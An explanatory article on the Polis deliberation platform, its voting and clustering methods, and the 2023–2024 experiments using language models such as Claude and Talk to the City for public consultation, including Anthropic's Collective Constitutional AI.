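# Polis and large language models: the deliberation experiments of 2023 and 2024

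## How Polis works and why its makers turned to language models

Polis is an open-source web platform on which a large group of people answers an open question. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's statements. The software groups people who vote alike, and lists the statements that divide the groups and those with support in every group. Colin Megill, Christopher Small and Michael Bjorkegren founded Polis, and its development began in 2012. A nonprofit, The Computational Democracy Project, now maintains it. Activists, researchers, journalists and governments have run conversations on it. In 2023 the makers and the AI company Anthropic tried using large language models, programs that process and write text, for the parts of the work that still took people many hours. Anthropic also used Polis that year to ask the public what rules an AI model should follow.

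The best-known use of Polis is in Taiwan. After the Sunflower Movement, the mass protests of 2014, the government asked g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers, for a way to consult the public nationwide. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*, the resulting process was first tested in August 2015, on how to regulate the ride service Uber.

### From an open question to a map of opinion

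An organiser writes a question and enters some seed statements so that the first visitors have something to vote on. In *Polis*, the makers' own account of the method, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) recommend a question as general as "What problems are you facing?" and warn against yes-or-no questions. Each participant sees one statement at a time and chooses agree, disagree or pass. Anyone can add a statement of up to 140 characters, but nobody can reply to one. Megill has said that Polis leaves out replies because voting takes far less effort than writing, so more people do it, and because votes without replies form a table that a computer can analyse.

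The order of the statements is random but weighted. Polis calculates a priority for each one and shows high-priority statements more often:

priority = [P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

P(agree) and P(pass) are the estimated chances that a participant agrees or passes, N is the number of votes so far, and E measures how much the statement helps tell participants apart. The last factor gives new statements more weight, starting at 9 and falling to 5 after five votes and to 3 after ten.

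Polis records all votes in a vote matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree counts as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Polis fills each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out participants who cast fewer than seven votes, a threshold that Small and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. In the Uber conversation, close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. After moderation and the seven-vote rule, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained.

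Each participant is now a row of 98 numbers, too many to plot. Principal component analysis reduces the row to two. It finds the direction along which participants differ most, then a second direction at right angles to the first, and plots everyone on those two axes. For Uber, the first axis ran from supporters to opponents of the company and captured 22% of the variation in the votes. The second had more to do with attitudes to regulation and captured 6.2%, so the map leaves out more than 70% of the variation. People who voted on few statements would all sit near the centre, because most of their cells hold averages, so Polis multiplies their distance from the centre by the square root of (all statements ÷ statements voted on). For someone who voted on 25 statements out of 100, this doubles the distance.

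Polis looks for opinion groups on this map with k-means clustering. The procedure starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number that best combines closeness within groups and distance between them. The display changes only after a new number has come out best four times in a row. Polis's makers acknowledge in the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* that there is no single right way to find such groups and that k-means can detect only simple patterns, but they value the method because it is predictable and easy to interpret.

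Finally, Polis automatically generates a report that lists the statements on which each group's members vote most differently from everyone else, along with the statements that have broad support. The Taiwanese participants split into a group for Uber and a group against it, but both groups agreed that the drivers should carry liability insurance.

### Group-aware consensus

A plain count of agree votes favours whatever the largest group likes. Polis therefore also computes a score called group-aware consensus, or group-informed consensus, for every statement s:

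GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s)

The sign ∏ means multiplying over all opinion groups g, and P(agree | g, s) is the estimated chance that a random member of group g agrees with statement s. Polis estimates it as (1 + agree votes in the group) ÷ (2 + all votes in the group). The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in the group has voted and pull estimates based on very few votes toward one half, so three agree votes out of three give 0.80 rather than 1.

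Suppose group A holds 80% of the participants and group B 20%, with enough votes that the small correction no longer matters.

| | Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Agree overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 95% | 60% | 88% | 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 |
| Statement 2 | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72 |

Statement 1 wins the straight vote but loses on group-aware consensus because group B's 60% counts as much in the product as group A's 95%, even though group B has a quarter as many members. The measure is designed to give small groups this weight. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* says that a single small group united against a statement can keep its score low even if everyone else supports it.

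The protection extends only to minorities that the clustering has found, not to dissenters scattered thinly across both groups. The score also falls as the number of groups rises, so it is a poor way to compare conversations. If 80% of every group agrees, the score is 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. It also doesn't measure how much people care, because mild agreement and strong conviction each count as one agree vote. High scores are common, too. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used Polis to collect rules for an AI model, and the scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96 with a median of 0.70.

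Connor (2026) rejects the word consensus, arguing in *Computing consensus* that the makers of Polis have turned it from something people reach by talking into a pattern that a computer finds in their votes. Connor's example is Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association near Amsterdam and gave up Polis after one trial. He could see no connection between the statements that the software presented as consensus, and he held that real consensus needs people to meet and discuss. This is one organiser's experience, and Connor found no other public criticism of the kind. But Connor describes the mechanism correctly, since participants never answer one another and the score records where their separate opinions coincide. In Taiwan, the organisers used Polis to prepare for face-to-face meetings, a more modest role than settling the matter.

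### What the software and the organiser decide

Every group-aware score depends on how Polis draws the groups, and until recently there was little evidence on how robust those groups are. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, collected data from 271 Polis conversations and analysed the 119 that had at least 100 voters and a clear voting period. About three quarters of these ended with two reported groups. Polis must choose two to five groups, so it cannot report that a public broadly agrees.

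The groups also depend on the history of the conversation, because Polis starts each new calculation from the result of the previous one. The exported data hold only the last state, and Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from them. Clustering the final votes from scratch, again allowing two to five groups, gave the same number of groups as Polis in 70 of 112 conversations, more in 33 and fewer in 9. The recomputed numbers are not necessarily better, but two reasonable calculations on the same votes disagreed in more than a third of cases. A headline such as "the public fell into two camps" is therefore partly a product of the software, and organisers would do well to run their own analysis after a conversation closes.

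The order in which Polis shows statements also matters. Because the priority formula multiplies by the chance of agreement, a statement with ten agree votes gets 121 times the priority of one with ten disagree votes, if both separate participants equally well. In conversations from March 2025 to July 2026, a programming error switched this weighting off and gave every statement the same chance of being shown.

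Organisers have at least as much influence. The median organiser in the study wrote 23 seed statements, and in the median conversation seeds made up 17.6% of all statements by the end. Of the opening seeds, 70% won a majority, compared with 84% of the statements that participants wrote. In 61% of the conversations, the organiser added more statements after voting had begun. About half of the conversations used strict moderation, which hides new statements until the organiser approves them.

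These decisions produce two kinds of conversation. In the first, few new statements get through and people can reach the end of the list; in the second, the list keeps growing. The median participant answered 93% of the available statements in the first kind and 15% in the second. Yet the number of votes in a first visit was similar (33 and 27), and the time spent was the same, at 226 seconds. Gelauff suspects that seeing the end of the list encourages people to continue. The data cannot prove this, because conversations were not assigned at random and a single Slovak organisation ran 22 of the 119.

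### The work that Polis leaves to people

When an organiser accepts a large number of statements, many repeat each other, because few people read a thousand statements before adding their own. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, call the search for near-duplicates the most time-consuming part of moderation, because a moderator has to compare each new statement with all earlier ones. For 1,000 statements, that comes to almost 500,000 pairs. If duplicates stay in, participants tire of the repetition, and issues with many similar statements get more weight in the opinion map.

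Removing repeated statements also has risks. Small changes of wording can change how people vote, and a moderator who keeps only one version of an idea chooses the wording they vote on. The makers had also seen moderators delete reasonable statements that challenged the premise of the question. By 2023 Small and colleagues had dropped their earlier advice and held that moderators should remove only abusive statements. The software that picks the next statement would then have to handle repetition, which it could not recognise at the time.

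After a conversation closes, someone has to explain in prose what each group believes and where the groups agree. This takes skill in data analysis and writing, as well as knowledge of the local subject. The automatic report adds little to the raw numbers, and Small and colleagues judged that it would need dozens of hours of further work before it could be given to someone like a mayor. That estimate comes from the makers' experience rather than timed trials, but Simon Wright, in seminar slides on the use of Polis, also lists moderation, analysis and report writing as difficult and slow.

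Most participants vote but write no statements. Polis's makers estimate that on average around 90% only vote, and in Gelauff's data 15.8% wrote at least one statement. Votes are therefore the only record of most participants' opinions, and they are sparse. Large conversations can have thousands of statements while most people vote on fewer than 100, which leaves over 90% of the vote matrix empty. The largest conversation described in the Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ*, in Germany, had over 33,000 participants, 1,000 statements and nearly two million votes. A full matrix would have held about 33 million votes, so about 94% of the cells were empty. Ordinary conversations are less sparse. Gelauff's median participant cast about 32 votes and the median conversation had 128 statements, which suggests that roughly a quarter of the cells hold a vote.

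Polis fills in missing votes with averages, which is crude. If three people agree with a statement and one disagrees, Polis enters +0.5 for everybody who never saw it, whatever their other votes suggest. The missing votes are also not random, because early visitors miss statements added later, and statements added on the last day get few votes. In 2021, Small and colleagues described their treatment of missing data as somewhat ad hoc.

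### Why the makers had avoided language processing

For its first decade, Polis's algorithms analysed only the votes on statements, not their text. The makers chose this approach because, as Small and colleagues recall, they thought in 2012 that language software could not reliably capture the nuances of short texts, while simple statistics on votes gave results that were more robust and easier to explain. Ignoring the text also meant that Polis could run in Traditional Chinese without adaptation. However, the software could not detect that two statements made the same point, name their shared topic or write a paragraph about them.

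The makers changed their minds when large language models arrived. They cite a 2020 paper on OpenAI's GPT-3 model as an example of the advance. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that continues or answers the text it is given. A user can give it a batch of statements with their vote counts and ask for a list of topics or a summary. The model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The model in the makers' first trials had a window of about 8,000 tokens, too small for a large conversation, so they had to feed it statements in batches.

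Language models can also produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers, so a computer can search thousands of statements for likely duplicates by comparing their embeddings. But Small and colleagues noticed that a statement and its exact opposite had almost identical embeddings, because both concern the same subject, so the computer cannot safely merge the statements it finds. Telling support from opposition still required the votes or a language model that processed the sentences themselves.

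In June 2023 Polis's makers set out six uses for language models, from the most feasible and least risky to the most speculative: sorting statements by topic, summarising results, helping moderators, choosing which statement to show next, finding points of consensus, and predicting how participants would have voted on statements they never saw. These predictions would fill the empty cells of the vote matrix better than an average could, but they would also put a machine's guess where a person's vote should be. The makers insisted that such guesses must never replace the participants.

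## The 2023 tools: Claude applied to Polis, and Talk to the City

Small and colleagues tried most of these uses on data from Bowling Green, Kentucky. In 2018 the Computational Democracy Project and the local newspaper had asked residents what should change to make the area a better place to live, work and spend time. About 2,000 of the city's 65,000 residents took part, or around 3%, compared with the 0.1% to 0.3% usual for such an exercise. Polis divided them into two opinion groups, which the researchers called Group 0, the more socially progressive, and Group 1. Participants still broadly agreed about traffic, development, internet access and the accountability of officials.

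Most of the tests used the version of Anthropic's language model, Claude, available in March 2023. Three of the nine authors worked at Anthropic. The authors described their purpose as more qualitative than quantitative, and they assessed topics and summaries only by comparing Claude's output with their own analysis of the conversation.

### Topics, summaries and drafted statements

To find topics, the authors gave Claude 50 statements at a time so that they would fit in its 8,000-token window. They then used a second prompt to have it merge the resulting lists into the smallest comprehensive set. Claude returned five broad headings with narrower topics under each, although they had not asked for two levels, and the list matched their expectations. The merging lost some information. An intermediate list had separate entries for weak competition among businesses such as grocery stores and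 for the legalisation of marijuana. The final list combined these as "Competition and legalization issues", which is too vague to identify either subject.

The first summaries used batches too. Claude received statements with their vote counts, summarised each batch and then merged the summaries. When the authors supplied the percentages for each group and asked where the groups differed, the answer included the sentence "Group 0 mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis". A reader can't tell from this what Group 0 believed. Its members could have rejected calls for more treatment or calls for longer prison sentences. People vote on individual statements, and a count of agreement with a whole topic has no clear meaning when the statements under it take different positions. The authors noticed the problem and expected better prompts to solve it.

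Anthropic then released a version of Claude with a window of 100,000 tokens, large enough for every statement from Bowling Green along with each group's votes. In a single pass, it generated a summary in which Group 0 was more in favour of treating addiction as a health issue and Group 1 was more in favour of harsher sentences for drug users. In the summary, Group 0 also overwhelmingly supported a fairness ordinance, a local law against discrimination, which Group 1 opposed. The authors judged these results far superior. But they had changed the model version as well as the window, and they did not have the summaries scored blind, so the test cannot show how much of the improvement came from the window.

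The longer summary probably also had mistakes. According to one line, Group 1 agreed more on "schools helping address budget cuts". One statement in the conversation proposed that schools help with the pension crisis by learning to live with budget cuts. If that was the source, Claude misreported a proposal that schools accept cuts as a proposal that they help address them.

Claude also drafted new statements that might win support from both groups. It worked only from the first batch summary, so the drafts were vague. A typical one was "Our differences make us stronger together." The authors thought the drafts had the tone of real consensus statements but acknowledged that only a live conversation could test them. They never showed the drafts to participants, because that would have required building the method into Polis. Many people would probably have agreed with statements that commit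 them to nothing, so even a high group-aware consensus score would have been weak evidence of common ground.

Participants should know when a machine wrote the statements they are voting on, but knowing may change their votes. The researchers suggested either announcing that a conversation contains some machine-written statements and identifying them at the end, or identifying each one right after the participant votes on it. They also tried having a model reword statements to appeal to the opposing group, but the results were so poor that they left them out of the paper.

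### Predicting how people will vote

To predict votes, the authors used a language model with 170 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that had not been further trained to act as an assistant. The prompt listed up to 30 of a participant's most recent votes, followed by a new statement. The model then assigned probabilities to "Agree" and "Disagree". The prompt had no option for a pass.

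The predictions were close to perfectly calibrated. When the model gave an 80% chance of agreement, people agreed about 80% of the time. In most cases the model was at least 90% confident, and the calibration held at that level too. Small and colleagues took this as a sign that language models were already very capable of understanding human opinions.

Calibration is different from accuracy. If 70% of all votes in a conversation are agree votes, a program that answers "70%" for every participant and every statement is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell any two participants apart. The Bowling Green predictions must have been more informative than that, since most were confident. If just over half were right at least 90% of the time and the rest at least 50% of the time, overall accuracy was above 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. This is only a lower limit calculated from the authors' description.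 They don't report accuracy or compare the predictions with a simple rule, such as guessing the majority's answer on each statement, which can do well when a town agrees on many things.

The paper's appendix gives the prompt and the 30-vote limit, but not the number of predictions or how the participants and statements were chosen. A sample full of popular statements would make confident predictions easy. The paper also describes no check on whether the model had seen the data in training, which was possible because the conversation took place in 2018 and its data are public. A model trained on the published results could give accurate odds on a statement without inferring anything from a person's earlier votes. A cleaner test would use a conversation held after the model's training data ended.

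The predictions were meant mainly for practical use. Polis could use them to show people the statements on which their votes were hardest to predict, or to judge a summary, since someone who has read a good summary should be able to guess how people voted. The paper also warned that a model might systematically misrepresent people whose opinions don't fit familiar ideological types. Organisers could guard against this by publishing real and inferred votes separately, with error margins.

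### Simulated participants

Small and colleagues rejected the idea of governments using a model's vote predictions instead of consulting the public "on both ethical and performance grounds". They wrote that replacing whole groups of people with simulations would be catastrophic for deliberation. They argued that deliberation gives people mutual understanding and a sense of civic power, which a simulation does not. They accepted simulated conversations for testing software, training facilitators and forming hypotheses to test on real people.

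Later research supports the objection about performance. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the profiles of 640 fictional Koreans and compared their answers to eight policy questions with national surveys. The average gap was 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. With OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, the simulated people reproduced the direction of a difference between demographic groups in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. They were also too alike. On the original questionnaire, two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents.

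The researchers then had groups of six simulated people debate for three rounds, and between 35% and 50% of the participants changed sides. Persuasion seems to explain little of the outcome in five of the six models, because the groups ended in nearly the same place when participants could not see what the others had written.

Jang and colleagues also compared the models with a real 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 simulated participants from the survey records of real respondents. Before any discussion, 57% of the real panel members who took a side wanted to resume construction, while the simulated shares ranged from 29% to 89%. The real three-day session barely moved opinion, from 59.3% to 59.2%. After the simulated debates, a majority of simulated participants favored halting construction in all six models. All six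 correctly named the real panel's recommendation when asked directly, so missing information alone doesn't explain the mismatch.

The study has limits. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes, and the simulated debates were much thinner than the real session, which had experts and moderators. Each simulated panel member was also based on only five facts about a person, such as age and party, whereas the Bowling Green model had up to 30 of a participant's own votes. The Korean results are therefore of little use for judging whether models can fill gaps in a real person's voting record, but they are strong evidence against replacing a public with demographic profiles. Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated debates to bring out arguments for people to examine, which is close to what Small and colleagues were willing to allow.

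Other work has found similar problems with simulated answers. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that Tan and colleagues found simulated survey answers in Singapore more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian profiles, which fits the 2023 warning about people outside the familiar types. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) cites studies in which simulated answers also varied with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), researchers matched 176 simulated Republicans one to one with real ones and found that the model overestimated the effect of its own edits to news.

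### Which group Claude resembled

Small and colleagues also used the Bowling Green statements to look for political bias. They asked Claude to agree, disagree or pass on each one and recorded the probability of each answer. They then compared these probabilities with the votes of each opinion group, measuring similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance:

distance(P, Q) = √[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)]

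P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, M is their average, and Σ is the sum over the three answers. With base-2 logarithms, the distance runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities with no overlap. If Claude's probabilities for agree, disagree and pass are 80%, 10% and 10%, its similarity is 0.88 to a group that voted 70%, 20% and 10%, and 0.52 to a group that voted 30%, 60% and 10%.

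Across the statements, Claude's answers differed from those of both groups but were closer to Group 0's. A t-test gave P = 1.86 × 10⁻⁴, so a difference at least this large would be very unlikely if Claude were equally similar to both groups. The P value does not measure the size of the difference, and it is valid only if the statements are independent, which is doubtful when many of them concern the same few issues.

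The result applies to one version of Claude, one wording of the prompt and one town. The prompt pushed Claude to choose an answer, and Claude passed less often than Group 0, though it had no experience of living in Bowling Green. The paper did not test whether the summaries favoured Group 0, and a model could favour one group in its own answers yet summarise both fairly. The method is more useful than the result, because any organiser can repeat it with another model to learn which group in the conversation that model resembles.

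### The proposed safeguards

Small and colleagues proposed safeguards that all keep people involved. Analysts should be able to correct the topics, and a person should check every summary. For moderation, a model could send possibly hateful statements to a human reviewer and let the rest appear at once, which would avoid the delays of strict moderation.

The authors also planned to show participants short summaries, each perhaps covering one group's view of one topic, so that people could say whether the summaries described them correctly. The authors could then train the model on these ratings. Polis is well suited to this because its users already judge short texts.

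In another safeguard, a model compares a summary with each statement in turn and scores the coverage from 1, where the summary ignores the statement, to 5, where it contains all the information. An analyst could then revise the summary to better cover the lowest-scoring statements. The authors demonstrated the scoring on a summary that a person had written, and they imagined an editor that would highlight neglected statements as the analyst typed. The scores can reveal omissions, but a summary could cover every statement fully and still contain a claim that nobody made. If a model also wrote the summary, the scoring model may miss the same things.

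### How Talk to the City groups ideas

The AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation in the United States and Britain, began work on a different tool, Talk to the City, in February 2023. The open-source software organises what people write or say in their own words. It accepts survey answers, interview transcripts and social media posts as well as Polis statements. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, the institute's Deger Turan said summarisation was central to getting public input longer than a tweet.

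Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Recursive Public*, describe how the tool worked that year, when they used it in a pilot consultation on AI governance:

1. A language model such as GPT-4 or Claude extracts the key arguments from each contribution and puts them in a similar style.
2. The tool turns each argument into an embedding.
3. UMAP, a method for simplifying long lists of numbers, reduces the embeddings to a few dimensions while trying to keep similar arguments close together, so that the tool can draw a map.
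4. Two methods help to find the groups. HDBSCAN looks for dense regions and can leave stray points out, while spectral clustering links similar points into a network and cuts it where the links are weakest.
5. A language model writes a label and a summary for each cluster.

The user can choose the number of clusters, and the tool divides the whole dataset into that many groups. Nishio (2024) points out in *Deep Cluster Extraction* that this gives a rough overview but is less useful for finding small, tight sets of opinions.

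Polis groups participants, while Talk to the City groups arguments by their content, so one person's arguments can end up in several clusters. This can be an advantage for open questions. Devine and colleagues had asked people for their priorities, and participants agreed on so much that the Polis map showed little structure. The Talk to the City map still separated subjects such as digital rights, the environment and geopolitics.

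The method likely has a weakness, because Small and colleagues found that a statement and its negation have almost identical embeddings. If 50 people wrote that the city should pass a fairness ordinance and 50 wrote that it should not, a map based on embeddings would probably put all 100 arguments in one cluster. The cluster's size would show how much people talked about the ordinance but not how many supported it, and a careless label could make an even split look like a shared concern. This is an inference rather than a measured failure of the tool, and other embeddings may separate opposites better.

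The "International governance" cluster in the 2023 pilot illustrates the risk. It combined proposals for a world government or a global AI agency, which participants rejected, with the idea of a permanent global forum, which they supported. The analysts could distinguish the rejected proposals from the supported one because they had Polis votes for every statement and wrote the cluster descriptions by hand. Interviews and free-text surveys don't provide such votes.

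### From maps to reports with quotations

By 2024 the institute had changed the method. *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?* (Turan and McKenzie, 2024) describes a version in which a language model processes all the text and proposes topics and subtopics, then extracts claims from each contribution, assigns them to subtopics and merges duplicates. Because a language model now sorts the claims, the method need not treat opposite claims as similar. Topics are still ordered by number of claims, which measures attention rather than support.

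Taiwan was an early user. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, supplied data from a 2023 consultation on generative AI. The tool also processed transcripts from the AI Assembly, five workshops that year with more than 400 participants and over 2,000 recorded opinions. It found themes, such as society and culture, that recurred in several workshops with different official subjects. One speaker says in a transcript on SayIt, an archive of public conversations in Taiwan, that such an analysis used to take senior researchers about a month.

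Turan and McKenzie also report errors. Some workshop participants asked whether technology would reduce patients' trips to hospital, and others asked whether fewer people would need to accompany them. The model merged these questions into a claim that caregivers might visit the hospital less often, which was not quite what either group had asked. They concluded that users should look for such conflation more than for outright invention.

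A more systematic check came from Michigan, where the institute interviewed 12 people, 10 of whom had been in prison. Each participant reviewed the claims that the model had drawn from their own interview. Of 529 claims, they flagged 26, or 4.9%, as inaccurate, in the wrong category or in need of removal. The rate varied from zero for six participants to 13.5% for one. Because participants reviewed a finished list, the figure doesn't count what the model left out. One woman had described living in an abandoned house after prison and repairing it until the owner signed it over to her. No version of the report included her story among its quotations about housing.

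In Japan, Takahiro Anno's 2024 campaign for governor of Tokyo used Talk to the City to map public opinion. Hirokazu Nishio, who worked on this, complained in *Putting a place where good discussions can take place after visualization* that people who had looked at a chart full of dots had nowhere to discuss it. In March 2025, Anno's team released its own tool, Kouchou AI, which reuses parts of Talk to the City and adds a search for dense clusters and a way to move from broad groups to narrower ones (Nishio, *public information AI*, 2025). Anno has since won a seat in the upper house of parliament, and the party he co-founded received more than 1.5 million votes, according to Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026).

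Talk to the City no longer centres on the map of dots. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it as a platform that turns public input into structured reports. According to the AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* from May 2024, a report has two levels of topics, specific claims under each, and the quotations behind every claim. Processing about 100 paragraph-length answers usually cost less than $10, but up to 10% of the extracted opinions were redundant or in the wrong category. Readers can use the quotations to check whether anyone made a claim, which they cannot do with the coverage scores of Small and colleagues. But to find a missing story like the one from Michigan, someone still has to go back to the full interviews or compare each contribution with the report.

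## Asking the public for AI rules: OpenAI's grants and Anthropic's public constitution

In May 2023, a month before Small and colleagues described uses for language models in Polis, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow. The announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and decides on an outcome by transparent means. It listed Polis among its inspirations. Perrigo reports in *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'* that Polis co-founder Colin Megill had visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters earlier that month.

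Each team had to involve at least 500 people and publish a report within fourteen weeks of winning a grant. OpenAI suggested questions about model behaviour, such as when an assistant may give medical advice or offer emotional support. It cared more about better methods than about the answers, and it told applicants that the results would not bind the company, "at least for now".

### What the ten teams learned

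Nearly 1,000 teams and individuals from 113 countries applied for OpenAI's grants. In January 2024 the company published the main lessons in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. The update gives no figures, so some of these changes may be chance differences between small samples. If the changes were real, a single round of voting would be a weak basis for a lasting rule.

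Some teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behave. A company that consults online volunteers will therefore tend to hear more approval than the public would give. Most teams found it very hard to reach people with little access to digital technology. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, had trouble even with those it reached, because speech recognition worked poorly in Tagalog and other local languages.

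The teams handled disagreement among participants differently. Collective Dialogues looked for policies with support across political divides. Every guideline that its American participants produced had more than 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike, even on vaccine information. Yet each session included a few people who thought an AI assistant should never be stopped from answering a question, and the majority outvoted them. Generative Social Choice selected a few positions that together represented the range of opinion. This keeps minority views in the result, but a developer who needs one default behaviour still has to choose between the positions.

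### The Recursive Public pilot

Recursive Public, the pilot that used Talk to the City to map arguments, was one of the ten projects. Chatham House, a British think tank, ran it with vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute. The name refers to the plan to feed the results of each consultation into the next. Devine and colleagues recruited 1,067 people: 528 internationally, 327 young people through a Chatham House network and 212 people in Taiwan. However, they put the number who took part in the online consultations at "700+".

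The international cohort used Polis to set priorities for AI governance. Of 389 statements, 307 (79%) had at least 70% agreement and 171 (44%) had at least 90%. For example, participants voted 83 to 4 that civil society, academia, industry and open-source developers should have a part in global regulation.

The other two cohorts discussed a harder question from OpenAI's list, whether an AI's answers on subjects such as women's rights and LGBTQ rights should change with local law and culture. In the youth cohort, only 2 of 51 statements reached 70% agreement and none reached 90%. Devine and colleagues concluded that people agree about AI governance in general but may disagree about particular decisions.

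That is plausible, but the people differed as well as the questions. In Taiwan, 43 of 75 statements on the same question reached 70%, so a narrow question doesn't always divide people. The young participants also agreed more than the count indicates, because it apparently includes only statements that people supported and leaves out those they jointly rejected. Of those who took a side, 79% opposed giving different answers on women's rights in different countries (207 to 55), and 72% opposed following the laws of a country that does not respect human rights (195 to 74). They were more divided on religion, voting 144 to 106 that AI tools should reflect the traditions of very religious countries. A developer could learn more from these three votes than from the finding that the group was split.

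The international cohort came from 52 countries, but 52% of its members lived in the UK, about 65% were male and 52% worked in or around AI. The organisers had recruited through social media, professional contacts and newsletters, including Effective Altruism London's. They defended the unrepresentative sample by saying that vTaiwan tries to involve the affected parties. For Uber, those parties were easy to identify: drivers, taxi companies, passengers and officials. AI affects nearly everyone, so a group in which half the members work with it leaves out most of the affected parties.

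Taiwan's parliament can act on the result of vTaiwan's usual process. It had no such role in the pilot, and Devine and colleagues called this a significant departure from the model. About 40 people in Taiwan also met face to face. Most agreed that AI companies should not determine whether an output is biased, but the group could not agree on who should.

### How 1,127 statements became 75 principles

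Anthropic's experiment did lead to a trained model. The company trains its Claude models with Constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of principles called a constitution. For each prompt, a grader model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a principle. Training rewards the kind of response the grader picks. Anthropic's employees had compiled the principles themselves, but in October 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project published a constitution based on public votes. Huang and colleagues described the work more fully in 2024.

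A survey firm recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not match for race. Participants also had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In trials without this screening, people had submitted confused or irrelevant text. Huang and colleagues expected the screening to introduce little bias, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But the screening required much more than having heard of ChatGPT, so the sample represented people who already followed generative AI.

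The organisers entered 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could write one, and they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues thought the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference, because only the earliest voters were more likely to see them. Yet nine of the 21 appear almost word for word in the final public constitution, including five of the seven from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* gives two examples of principles that resemble the company's own. The first, on the rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment, began as one of those five seeds. This match is therefore not independent evidence that the public and the company agree, although the public might have proposed the same rule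 unprompted.

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements on its own, using criteria set in advance, and kept 275 of the 1,127. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity. It reworded some statements instead of deleting them. The criteria drew on existing guidelines for moderating Polis conversations, including the Computational Democracy Project's, although Small and colleagues had argued in 2023 for removing only abusive statements.

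The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the estimated agreement in each opinion group. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took statements from the top of the public list until they had 95 ideas there too. This kept the two documents comparable and reduced the risk that training would fail. Matching the number of ideas set the cut-off at a score of 0.723. Polis had found two opinion groups, so a statement equally popular in both needed about 85% agreement in each.

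Finally, three researchers merged similar statements, and the team reworded the results by hand as instructions to the grader. "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive" became "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." This changed the meaning slightly, from a ban to a preference between two answers. Some of the 75 principles are too vague to guide much, such as the one that favours the response with "the most good qualities".

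The selection also removed some hard questions. One seed statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the public constitution has no principle on which should come first. It also doesn't rank its principles, so any conflict between them is left to the model. The published procedure includes no step for participants to approve the final text.

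Huang and colleagues estimated that the two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. It had no close match for Anthropic's rules on medical advice or content suitable for children.

### Two models that differed only in their constitution

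The researchers trained two models, which they called Public and Standard, one on each constitution. They used the same data, settings and number of training steps for both, so they could attribute differences between the models to the constitutions. Both models were the size of Claude Instant, Anthropic's smaller model at the time.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, questions on many academic subjects | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
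| GSM8K, school mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, Elo score from human raters | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score from human raters | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

An Elo score summarises how often raters prefer one model to another. A 22-point lead means raters would choose the Standard model's answer about 53% of the time, so the Public model was slightly less harmless. The paper describes this result carelessly, labelling the scores "Harmfulness" in its results table and then interpreting the gap as a difference in helpfulness, though the surrounding discussion is about harmlessness. It calls the gap only just statistically significant, whereas Huang and colleagues reported no significant difference in 2023.

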